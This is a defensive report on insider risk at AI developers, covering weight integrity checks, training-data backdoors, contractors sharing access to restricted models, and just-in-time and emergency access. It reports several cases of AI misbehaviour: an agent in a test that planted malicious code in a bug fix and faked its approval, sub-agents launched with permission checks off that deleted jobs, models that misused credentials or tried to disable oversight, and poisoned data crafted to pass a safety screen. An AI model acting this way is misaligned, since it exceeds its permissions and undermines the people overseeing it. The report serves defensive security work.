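When a server starts, it verifies the signature on the list and calculates the hash of each file it will load. If any hash differs from the list, the server does not run the model. This check is practical even for very large files. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes, and 64 cores working on separate files need about half a minute.

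Suppose a developer stores a model as 200 files and has a signed list of their hashes. An engineer replaces file 137 with an altered file of the same name and size. The running servers are unaffected at first because they already hold the original weights in memory. That night a server restarts, reads the files and finds that the hash of file 137 doesn't match the list. It refuses to load the model and raises an alert that names the file, so security staff can look up who last wrote to it. The other servers keep running, and customers notice nothing. The engineer can't sign a new list that matches the altered file without the private key.

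This check could have caught some of the sabotage that Tian's former colleagues allege. Their text encoder was a public model, so the team could have compared its copy with the original before every training run. If their account is right, the altered weights would have failed that comparison in March. Hashing only the encoder would not have caught the replaced system files they also describe, so the signed list needs to cover software as well as weights.

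An administrator may still be able to remove this check from the server's software, or alter the weights in memory after the server has loaded them. The checking software therefore needs to be verified too, ideally through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. Old releases still carry valid signatures, so an insider could reinstall a version with a known weakness unless the company withdraws its approval of retired versions. Agent credentials change too often for a fixed hash to be useful, but the company can regularly compare each credential's permissions with an approved list.

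### Rolling out, testing and rolling back

A reviewer can approve a bad change by mistake, and a staged rollout limits how many people that change reaches. The company sends the new version to perhaps 1% of traffic, watches it for a day and then widens the rollout. If the May change to Grok had gone to 1% of replies first, roughly a hundredth as many people would have seen its effects in the same few hours. A new prompt can change behaviour as abruptly as a new model, so prompt edits should also be staged, even when they seem too minor to need it.

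After each change, automated tests send the live system a fixed set of requests and compare the answers with earlier ones. The set should include requests that a classifier ought to block, sent through every type of account, because ordinary requests won't reveal that somebody has switched the classifier off. For an agent, the tests have to check the results of its actions as well as its conversations. A test could give a bookkeeping agent a dummy invoice and check the message that arrives in the dummy client's mailbox. Someone who knows the test requests can design a change that doesn't affect those answers, so it makes sense to hide some of the requests from the people who can edit the system.

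If the tests fail, the company rolls back to the last good release. Rolling back a prompt can take minutes, though it doesn't recover money an agent has already sent. Tampered fine-tuning data is harder to undo, because the company first has to work out when the bad examples were added. If the tampering went on for four and a half months, several releases may be affected.

Rollback also requires an intact earlier copy, which an insider may be able to reach as well. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), based on a report by Red Star News, describes the case of a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang. His company had moved his department's data to new servers and told the staff they were no longer allowed to use the old ones. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked, started deleting another department's files and went home.

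Operations staff stopped the deletion after more than 17 hours. It affected about 89 terabytes in a folder that held the department's models and their training data, and it halted the department's development projects. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. The company had sent a message withdrawing his permission but had left his login active. He probably could not have accessed a backup kept under a separate login.

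### When the approved file is already bad

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, but approval may have been a mistake. Suppose a labelling contractor adds doctored examples to the data for the next update, which train the bookkeeping agent to ignore its rule about bank details whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The developer trains the model and runs 10,000 test requests. If the phrase appears in one ordinary request in a million, there is about a 1% chance that any of the tests contains it. The model passes, the release manager signs its hash, and the hash matches every time a server restarts. The check then helps keep the backdoor in place, because repairing the file without a new approval would set off the alarm.

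Screening the training data, the obvious remedy, has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. They let Claude practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. A contractor who submits one batch a week would not get that much practice, but somebody who maintains the screening tool might.

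A developer also can't count on repairing the model afterwards. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of the weakness may remain after treatment. They also found that models pick up similar flaws by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An investigator who finds a trigger may therefore be unable to tell whether someone put it there.

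Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, and monitoring of its behaviour in use. Records of origin seem especially valuable against insider tampering, because a developer who knows who supplied each batch of data and which releases used it can discard the suspect data and retrain from an earlier version.

### Provable inference

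A hash check at loading confirms which weights a server started with, but not what produced a later answer, since somebody may have altered the weights in memory or sent the request to a different model. Anthropic has been working on this problem. Its *Previous goals* (2026) defines provable inference as a technique for "signing" a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. The company was concerned about very sophisticated attackers who might modify its models after training to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

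An ordinary signature on an answer shows which machine sent it and that nobody has altered it since. Linking the answer to particular weights takes more work. One possible method is to rerun a sample of requests on a separate, trusted machine that holds the approved weights and compare the answers. If an insider diverts one request in 10,000 to an altered model and the checker reruns a random 1% of all requests, it will retest about one diverted request for every million requests the service handles, or about a hundred a day for a service that handles 100 million a day. However, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to tolerate small mismatches and might miss a subtle alteration. Anthropic's description of the project does not specify its method.

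Anthropic adopted the goal in April 2026 and counts it as completed on 30 September, the target date. It built a prototype that runs on production inference, the computing that answers real requests, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all of its internal token traffic. This has exposed one fault, which Anthropic called extremely rare and benign. In October it renamed the work "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

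Catching a real fault is modest evidence that the signing works, but little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to evade it. Anthropic gave no figures for how much production traffic the prototype covers or how small a change it can detect. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) expected to finish the project by the time its systems could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027.

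Even a finished version would confirm only that the approved weights produced the answer. It would miss a backdoor inserted before the approval, and it would miss a change like the one to Grok in May 2025, which altered the system prompt and left the weights alone. To detect a prompt change, the signature would have to cover the system prompt as well as the answer, and somebody would have to compare the signed prompt with the approved one.

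## Selling or sharing access to a model

A contractor can share or sell access to a model by giving someone else a password. Egress limits and file hash checks won't detect this, because the other person sends ordinary requests to the approved model without copying weights or changing files. For many purposes, a buyer wants only the model's answers.

### What a buyer gets

Someone who buys a stolen API key can at least run their own work at the owner's expense, because the owner pays for every request made with it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks people already have a strong financial incentive to hijack its models just to run ordinary jobs for free.

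A contractor's login may also give access to a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has a broader set of blocking classifiers, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations. The extra value of a Mythos 5 login therefore comes from the answers that Fable 5's classifiers would block.

Those answers can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access and their safeguards off. ai.rud.is reported that the models acted against real targets in ten runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make the change look approved. Nobody had authorized attacks on real targets,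 but someone who buys access to a model could ask it to carry them out.

AI can also help attackers in more ordinary ways. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) puts more weight on attackers using AI to work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources, and plays down the common fear of AI developing exploits at scale.

A rival developer may want the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. To make its outputs less useful for distillation, the company summarizes the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between tool calls. Anthropic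 says these defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

ai.rud.is also relayed Anthropic's view that stricter customer checks and better distillation defences make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. The same reasoning should apply to a contractor's login, which gets more valuable as the front door gets harder to use. It is also much easier to hand over than 2 terabytes of weights.

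### The forum that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. In tests, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a working attack overnight and found one ready in the morning. Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners and about 40 other organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems first.

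A small group outside the programme gained access on the day of the announcement. Its members belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined the credentials of one member, who worked for an evaluation contractor, with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people for AI training work. The group used the stolen details, which showed how Anthropic had set things up in the past, to guess the new model's web address.

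Keeping a model's web address secret is weak protection, particularly when a company names its models predictably. The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had given it to the contractor for work, yet the credentials still gave access to the model. If the server had checked each request against a list of the models assigned to that person, it would have refused access even with the correct address.

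Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. The Next Web called the episode as much a failure of vendor security as a failure to govern the model. That seems fair, because the vendor had apparently failed to stop other people from using its worker's login, and Anthropic decided which of its models a vendor's login could access.

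None of these accounts mentions a payment, and the group reportedly described its motive as curiosity. It had used the model regularly but not for attacks. According to SiliconANGLE, it avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. A monitor that looks for harmful requests would probably have missed this group, because its requests were harmless even though its access was unauthorized.

A leak may have been likely because so many people had legitimate access. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for the article, estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies could use the model, and said a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have access, but the only evidence he offered was how easily a Discord group had gained it.

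### The labelling contractors' API key

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a similar-sounding case, in which labelling contractors obtained an API key by exploiting a flaw in the data collection website where they worked.

The Next Web reported that the key worked for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks the models it gave access to included Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block biological weapons content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customers' data or breached the company's core networks.

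The two accounts may well describe one event:

| | Press accounts from April | Risk Report, as summarized in August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A private online group, including one contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The employee's credentials and a guessed web address | An API key exposed by a flaw in a data collection platform |
| Models | Mythos Preview and, according to Bloomberg's source, other unreleased models | Several models, including Mythos Preview |
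| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April until at least about 21 April | About two weeks |
| Where it happened | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |

The dates fit closely. Bloomberg published two weeks after the announcement, and a journalist's request for comment would count as an outside tip. The methods are also compatible, since a key proves the sender has permission and a web address tells the software where to send the request. The reporters could have used "credentials" to mean the key.

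Some details fit less well. The August summaries describe several contractors and no outsiders, whereas the April reports describe one contractor and a group of friends. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez on 23 April, Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access. If Anthropic had learned of the access from Bloomberg and shut it down in 90 minutes, the group should have lost it by the time the story appeared, unless Bloomberg's information was slightly out of date.

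A single event seems more likely than two, because it would be quite a coincidence for two separate groups to reach the same restricted model through vendors in the same month. This is an inference, since the August accounts by ai.rud.is and The Next Web do not mention the Discord group. Anyone counting incidents should probably count one and note the doubt.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the risk from the key as low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have used it for biological weapons, but was far more worried about distillation. A program that sends one request every ten seconds collects 10,000 answers in about 28 hours, so two weeks would have been ample time. No public account reports that anyone did this.

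### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

The same report disclosed a larger failure, which Anthropic treats as a separate incident. Anthropic itself had given roughly 50,000 people access to models without the biological classifiers and had not noticed, whereas the contractors with the API key had to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, because each request carried a flag, a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag also stopped the recording of suspicious requests, so reviewers had no records to check for patterns.

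The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which gave them far more freedom than rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors that vetted them could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less demanding of its categories for people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role, in which people try to make a model misbehave, would have been enough.

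After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
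| Everything else | 62 | All of them |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

This is fairly good evidence for ordinary labelling work, because the search covered every human message and people read every remaining flag. It is weaker evidence for red-teaming, the job Anthropic thought an attacker could have used. A malicious red-teamer's questions would look much like an honest one's, and staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. If they drew those 30 from the 378 flagged ones, and five of the 378 were malicious, the sample had about a 66% chance of containing none of the five.

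Anthropic also argued that the conversations were mostly short, and that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi, discussing the general claim, objected that a single conversation could help a lot if someone might be stuck on only one or a few specific problems. The platform's numbers also weaken the argument a little, since the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each and a patient person could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The human review of the flagged transcripts is better evidence than the length of the conversations.

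Anthropic said the failure made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Its previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

The gap and the stolen key also made each other worse. The labelling contractor's key would have been less valuable if the models it gave access to had kept their classifiers. Both problems ended in April 2026, so the investigation of the key may have led Anthropic to the gap, but the published accounts do not explain how Anthropic found the gap.

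### Giving contractors less to sell

A labelling platform can keep its API key on its server. The contractor signs in under their own name, the platform forwards only the requests the task allows, and the key never reaches the contractor's browser. A flaw in the platform might still expose the key, so the model's servers should also reject it if it arrives from outside the platform's network. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic already applies a similar rule to privileged operations involving its weights and also requires hardware security keys for them.

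Each person needs a separate credential. If 300 contractors share one key, the log shows only that a request came from one of them or somebody they know. With separate credentials, security staff can trace the request to one account and look for signs of sharing, such as logins from two cities within ten minutes. A physical security key is harder to share than a password because nobody can paste it into a chat, but a contractor can still sign in and type a buyer's questions or run a program that passes them on.

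The next limit is on which models and functions a credential gives access to. A contractor who compares pairs of finished answers doesn't need to converse with a model, and someone who rates one model's poetry doesn't need access to an unreleased model that can break into computers. The developer has to enforce these limits on its own servers for every request, because hiding the other models from the contractor's menu doesn't stop someone who can guess their addresses.

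Safeguards should be on for contractors unless a named person needs them off for a particular job. Red-teamers sometimes need this, but even then the developer can record flagged requests without blocking the answers. Anthropic used a single setting to control both blocking and recording. With separate settings, reviewers would have regularly seen flagged requests from the vendors' platforms, and somebody would probably have asked why nothing was blocking them.

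Usage caps are especially useful against distillation. Spread over eleven months, 2,660 exchanges come to about eight a day per contractor, although people on full-time projects would need far more. Suppose the developer allows 200 requests a day for each person:

| Use of the credential | Requests in two weeks | Time to collect 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, one request every ten seconds | About 121,000 | 28 hours |
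| One person, capped at 200 a day | 2,800 | 50 days |
| Five people pooling their accounts, each capped at 200 a day | 14,000 | 10 days |

With the cap, a job that would take one evening and the following day requires weeks or several accomplices, which gives the developer more time to notice. The cap does almost nothing to stop a buyer who wants one dangerous answer, and the classifiers and the choice of models matter much more in that case.

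### Screening through vendors

A developer that hires through vendors usually doesn't know the people it gives access to. The contract can require the vendor to screen them, but the developer also has to check that this happens. Anthropic's admission about its vendors implies that an attacker could have passed any checks the vendors ran.

A reasonable minimum is for the vendor to verify each person's identity before issuing a login, and to give the developer a list linking every login to a verified person. The developer can then audit a sample of the verification records itself. It should also ask whether the vendor uses subcontractors, who may be less careful than the vendor. People who will use a model with its safeguards off need a stricter check, ideally by the developer, since that is the job a malicious applicant would want.

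Screening has limits when the workforce is large. If one contractor in 10,000 would sell access for enough money, there would be about five such people among 50,000 contractors. Most of them would have clean records and might not yet have received an offer, so a check that caught four of the five would be impressive, but it would still miss one.

Reducing the number of people who have valuable access to sell may achieve more. If only 500 of the 50,000 need a model without safeguards, the expected number of sellers among those 500 is 0.05 before any screening, a hundredfold reduction. The real reduction would be smaller because people with bad intentions would seek out those 500 jobs, which is a good reason to spend most of the screening budget on them.

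The vendor's records need protection too. The Mercor breach helped the Discord group work out where to use a login, though it did not give them one. A vendor may know the names of unreleased models, the layout of the developer's systems and which workers have access to what. Criminals could use a list of those workers to find someone to bribe. It seems prudent for a developer to give vendors as little of this information as the work allows, and to assume that outsiders will eventually see it.

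### Cutting off access quickly

Anthropic contained the stolen key within 90 minutes, which shows that it could quickly cut off a vendor's access without a long negotiation. But Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks, and almost all of that time passed before the company found the problem. Finding it after two days would have made the exposure about 86% shorter, whereas taking nine hours to respond instead of an hour and a half would have made it only about 2% longer.

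An outsider had to tell Anthropic about the key. Any developer should therefore make it easy for contractors, researchers and journalists to report a leak, and have someone on duty who can act on the report. Tips are a poor substitute for detection, though, because they depend on an outsider knowing about the leak and choosing to report it, and anyone who had bought access would have strong reason not to.

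The developer is more likely to detect shared access if it monitors how people use an account as well as what they ask. The Discord group could avoid suspicious questions, but it still had to send requests to Mythos Preview. If the contractor had no assignment that involved the model, the first request on 7 April was enough to justify an alert. Permissions that expire with each assignment would also close some forgotten access routes before anyone finds them.

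Separate credentials also make access easier to revoke. Disabling a key that 300 people share stops all their work, so staff may hesitate while they look for proof. Suspending one contractor's login for an afternoon disrupts very little work, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The developer should be able to suspend a login on its own servers at any hour, without waiting for the vendor.

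## Granting access only for the job in hand

An engineer who repairs inference servers for a few hours a month often has a login that works all year. This is standing access, meaning permission that stays active even when there is no work to do. It is convenient for the engineer, but it also lets anyone who steals the engineer's password get in at any time.

The alternative is just-in-time access. An engineer requests it for one stated job, and it expires after a short time. Between jobs, the engineer can't log in to the servers.

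### From request to expiry

A company usually has to start by finding out who uses which permissions. Three months of access records will probably show that many people never used some of theirs. Security staff can remove those first, then move occasional users to a request system, and move daily users once that system works smoothly. Automated accounts need more care, because a script that runs once a year may not appear in the records, and nobody will notice that it has lost its permission until it fails.

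As part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It gave no figures and did not describe how staff now get access when they need it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* limits access to the parameters of unreleased models to authorized staff and commits the company to reviewing that access regularly, but sets no expiry time. Reviews remove unneeded access more slowly than an expiry time would. If a company reviews permissions every quarter, an unneeded one can last for three months, and a reviewer with 300 names to check may well approve them all.

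Suppose a server fails to load a new version of a model. The engineer on duty submits a request that names the fault report, the server, the work and the time she needs. Software checks that the report exists, that she is on duty and that she has named the right machine. For more sensitive systems, a second person also has to approve. She then gets one hour's permission to read that server's error messages and restart it. She can't open the weight files or log in to any other server. If the fault turns out to be in the storage system, she has to make another request, which is annoying but should take only a minute or two.

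The scope of a permission matters as much as its duration. Someone with full administrator rights for an hour can create an account that still works after those rights expire. Temporary permissions should therefore exclude the power to create accounts, keys or scheduled jobs, unless the work requires it. When it does, somebody should check afterwards what the engineer created.

When access expires, the system also has to close any open connections. Some systems check permission only at login, so a person who logs in five minutes before the deadline may stay connected long after it. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour, which gives a thief less time to use stolen credentials. Re-authentication confirms who is connected but doesn't check whether the job is finished, so a dishonest engineer can keep re-authenticating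 after the work is done.

After the access expires, a reviewer compares a sample of the sessions with the jobs people said they needed access for. If an engineer asked for access to restart a server and then listed the contents of the weight store, somebody should ask why.

### What the hours leave out

Suppose a developer has forty operations engineers with standing access to its inference servers. A year has 8,760 hours, so together they hold 350,400 person-hours of access. If each engineer instead gets four three-hour grants a month, the total falls to 5,760 person-hours, or 1.6% of what it was. The developer then has to approve 1,920 requests a year, about five a day, which takes 160 hours at five minutes each.

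Limiting access this way helps most against somebody who steals a password. At a random moment, the stolen login has only a 1.6% chance of opening anything, and the thief has to make a convincing request to get more access. It helps much less against a dishonest engineer, who can choose the moment and cite real faults in a request.

The total also doesn't measure how much a person can do in an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, someone could copy 1.35 terabytes of the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in one three-hour grant, and the rest in a second grant.

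Short grants work much better with an egress limit. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, copying the model takes about 185 days of continuous access, so an engineer with 12 hours of access a month would need about 31 years. If the engineer can leave a program running after the grant expires, the time falls back to about 185 days.

Other accounts can easily outweigh the forty engineers:

| Who or what has access | Hours of access a year |
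|---|---|
| Forty engineers with four three-hour grants a month each | 5,760 |
| One automated account with standing access | 8,760 |
| Two administrators who can grant themselves access at any time | 17,520 |

One forgotten script with standing access therefore adds more hours of access than all the engineers combined. An hour of access to the weights also counts the same in these figures as an hour of access to error messages, so it makes sense to keep a separate total for each kind of access.

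Just-in-time access also does not reduce the number of potential insiders. Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders includes people who can request temporary access, so all forty engineers meet it both before and after the change.

### Fixing faults without seeing the data

Many repairs don't require anyone to see the weights or a customer's data. A support tool can restart a server, reset a login or rerun a failed request with made-up data. It can show an engineer error codes, response times and the size of a request, but hide the request's text. If a bookkeeping agent fails to send a reminder, the engineer may only need to know that the email service rejected the agent's credentials.

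A support agent sometimes needs to read the text of a conversation, for instance when a customer complains about a strange answer. The tool can then prompt the customer to share that one conversation, and remove the agent's access when the agent closes the case. Reading every conversation in the account would need a separate request.

These tools also have weaknesses. Error messages sometimes contain pieces of the data that caused the error, so the tool has to remove that data. The tool also needs powerful credentials to carry out repairs, and the people who maintain it may be able to use those credentials directly. Building such a tool moves some of the risk from a large support team to a small group of engineers, which is still an improvement if the company watches that group closely.

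Some faults require a person to enter a customer's environment. Several cloud services let the customer approve this access first, through features such as Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval. The provider's engineer submits a request with a reason, and the customer approves or refuses it. If the customer doesn't answer, the engineer is normally denied access.

An AI developer is the customer in this arrangement when it rents machines to run its model, and the provider when one of its support agents wants to read a bookkeeping firm's conversations. In both cases, the customer needs someone on duty at night to answer access requests.

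Customers may find it hard to refuse access requests. A firm whose service is down wants the engineer in quickly, and probably can't judge whether the repair requires access to a server's memory or only its settings. The requests may be more useful as a warning, since one that arrives when the customer hasn't reported a fault is worth checking by phone.

Customer approval also has gaps. Microsoft allows its engineers to skip asking for approval in some emergencies, such as a major outage. The provider also runs the approval system, so the system offers little protection against the scenario that worried Habryka, in which a cloud company's own executives order a team to take the weights.

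### Emergency access

Emergency access lets engineers bypass normal approval during an outage, with a review afterwards. If the service fails at 3 a.m., the approver may be asleep, or the outage may also have taken down the system for requesting access. Without an official way to bypass approval, engineers will probably create an unofficial one, such as a shared administrator password that nobody changes.

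Emergency approval can become the normal route because it is faster. If ordinary approval takes forty minutes and emergency approval takes one, an engineer with a deadline has a good reason to call an ordinary fault an emergency. In the example above, if 5% of the 1,920 yearly grants use the emergency route, reviewers have 96 cases to check, which takes 48 hours a year at half an hour each. If the share reaches 40%, they have 768 cases, which take 384 hours, and they will probably start to skim.

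The monthly share of grants that use the emergency route is therefore worth tracking. If it rises, the company should first look at why the ordinary route is slow, because reprimanding the engineers would leave the forty-minute wait in place. One possible fix is to have software immediately approve low-risk requests that match an open fault report.

Security staff should get an alert as soon as someone uses emergency access, since a theft may be over before anyone reviews what happened. On the next working day, a reviewer from outside the engineer's team checks that there was an outage, that the engineer's actions fit it, and that the access has ended. If the engineer used a stored password, somebody changes it.

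Emergency permissions can still be narrow. Engineers can deal with many outages by restarting servers, rolling back a release or redirecting traffic, and none of this requires permission to copy the model's weights out of the company's systems.

At least two people should be able to open the access route independently, so that one person can't lock everyone else out. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes Terry Childs among past insider cases. Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network.

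### Last days and dismissals

On 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer support worker had deactivated the account on their last day. The worker, a contractor, later told TechCrunch that he had responded to a user's report about the account near the end of his shift and had not expected it to be deactivated.

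The Twitter support worker who deactivated President Trump's account on his last day was still employed when he did it, so cutting off his access at the end of that day would not have helped. The company could have removed his permissions a day early, but it can't do this for everyone who is about to leave, and some people leave without notice. The weakness was that one support worker could deactivate a president's account alone. Twitter could restore the account quickly, which is a good argument for giving support staff only actions that somebody can undo.

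The Akhter case caused more lasting damage. Opexus, a Washington contractor, provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. It employed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had pleaded guilty to hacking-related crimes in 2015. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a client agency, discovered their criminal records and warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were insider threats.

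Opexus fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus has disabled Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb gets in |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database, then deletes it |
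| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 5:52 p.m. | Muneeb has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Opexus applied a working control to only one of the brothers. The other deleted a database every 35 seconds on average for 56 minutes. The brothers' limited skill offered little protection, because they used an AI tool when they didn't know the commands. Muneeb also asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, published after Sohaib's trial, says the deletions took several hours, so the exact times are less certain than the sequence.

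The jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Muneeb had already pleaded guilty on 15 April to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The court originally planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December without saying which brother it concerns. Neither brother's sentence appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

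Some agencies seem to have permanently lost all public-records requests from 14 to 18 February, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Another agency lost its request records from 18 February to 18 March.

In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, Opexus admitted that it had not handled the dismissals properly and said it had since reinforced training for its human resources staff to follow its existing procedures. Training may help, but someone can still forget one of two accounts. It seems safer to connect the staff records to the access system, so that entering a dismissal time automatically disables every login and closes every open connection at that time. For a planned dismissal, this should happen just before the meeting starts.

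Just-in-time access would have made the mistake much less damaging. If Muneeb had needed a new grant to touch the databases, his working login would not have given access to them at 4:55 unless he was in the middle of a job. An engineer with 12 hours of grants a month, all in working hours, has access for roughly 7% of working hours. A rule that no one person can delete a live database would have helped during that 7%.

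Neither measure would have recovered what the brothers had already taken. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database, and somebody then used it to open the person's email. If the system had required a stated job, Sohaib would at least have had to make one up, and a better-designed system would not have stored passwords in a readable form.

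A departing employee may also have equipment and accounts that belong to other organizations. The indictment alleges that, two days after his dismissal, Muneeb tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop. He also still had a government agency's identity card when he drove to Texas four days later. A departure checklist should therefore include other organizations' equipment and accounts, along with API keys, shared passwords, scheduled jobs and any laptop the person has at home. The company also has to test that each login no longer works. In the Beijing case, Wang received a message that his permission had ended, but his old password still worked.

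### AI agents that do maintenance

AI agents now do some of the same repair work, often under an engineer's login. Such an agent can use everything the engineer can, and the log may show only the engineer's name. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its employees occasionally ran small agent prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

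Each agent needs its own identity so that security staff can see which actions it took and shut it off without locking out the engineer who started it. Its permissions should cover only one task and expire when that task ends. This is easier to arrange for agents than for people, who can get impatient if they have to request a new credential for every task.

A time limit restricts an agent less than a person, though, because an agent can issue commands much faster than Muneeb Akhter did, and a company may run hundreds of copies at once. The number of actions needs a limit too. For example, a clean-up agent might be allowed to delete 20 jobs before a person has to confirm more. The computing cluster has to enforce this limit, because a limit in the agent's own settings can be lost. In one case, an Anthropic agent started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted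 a large number of jobs. Sub-agents should never receive more permissions than the agent that started them, and their deletions should count towards its limit.

Instructions are a poor substitute for these limits, because an agent may misread or ignore them. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models tried to disable the mechanisms that oversee them. If an agent's credentials don't allow changes to the monitoring, the agent can't use them to weaken it, whether by mistake or on purpose. An agent that needs to change a monitor for legitimate work can request permission from a person, who should see exactly which setting would change.

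Asking a person to approve every command doesn't work well either. Anthropic's coding tool usually shows users any command that isn't on their approved list, but the company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought users probably paid little attention because almost all the commands were harmless. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. It is probably better to ask people about a few consequential actions and let the permissions block the rest.

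The rules for human insiders may not cover agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the US government's definitions refer to "a person" or to personnel. They want agencies that use AI in high-stakes work to define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and to have a procedure for revoking access promptly. Much of their evidence comes from controlled tests, and they acknowledge that deployed models may behave differently. But a revocation procedure is useful even if agents only make mistakes, as Anthropic believes happened with the deleted jobs.

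Each agent should have a named human owner, who decides what access it needs, receives its alerts and confirms every few months that it is still needed. The owner should be one person rather than, say, the infrastructure team, because everyone on a team may assume that somebody else is watching. When the owner leaves, the agent should stop until another person takes it over. Otherwise an engineer who expects to be fired could set up an agent in advance, and its credentials would still work after the company had disabled the engineer's own.

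## Requiring two people for sensitive actions

One engineer can do a lot of harm even with a permission that expires after an hour. A two-person rule, also called two-party or multi-party authorization, requires a second person to approve or join a sensitive action. It is one of the few safeguards aimed at a trusted engineer with a genuine reason to log in, but it is easy to set up in a way that stops almost nothing.

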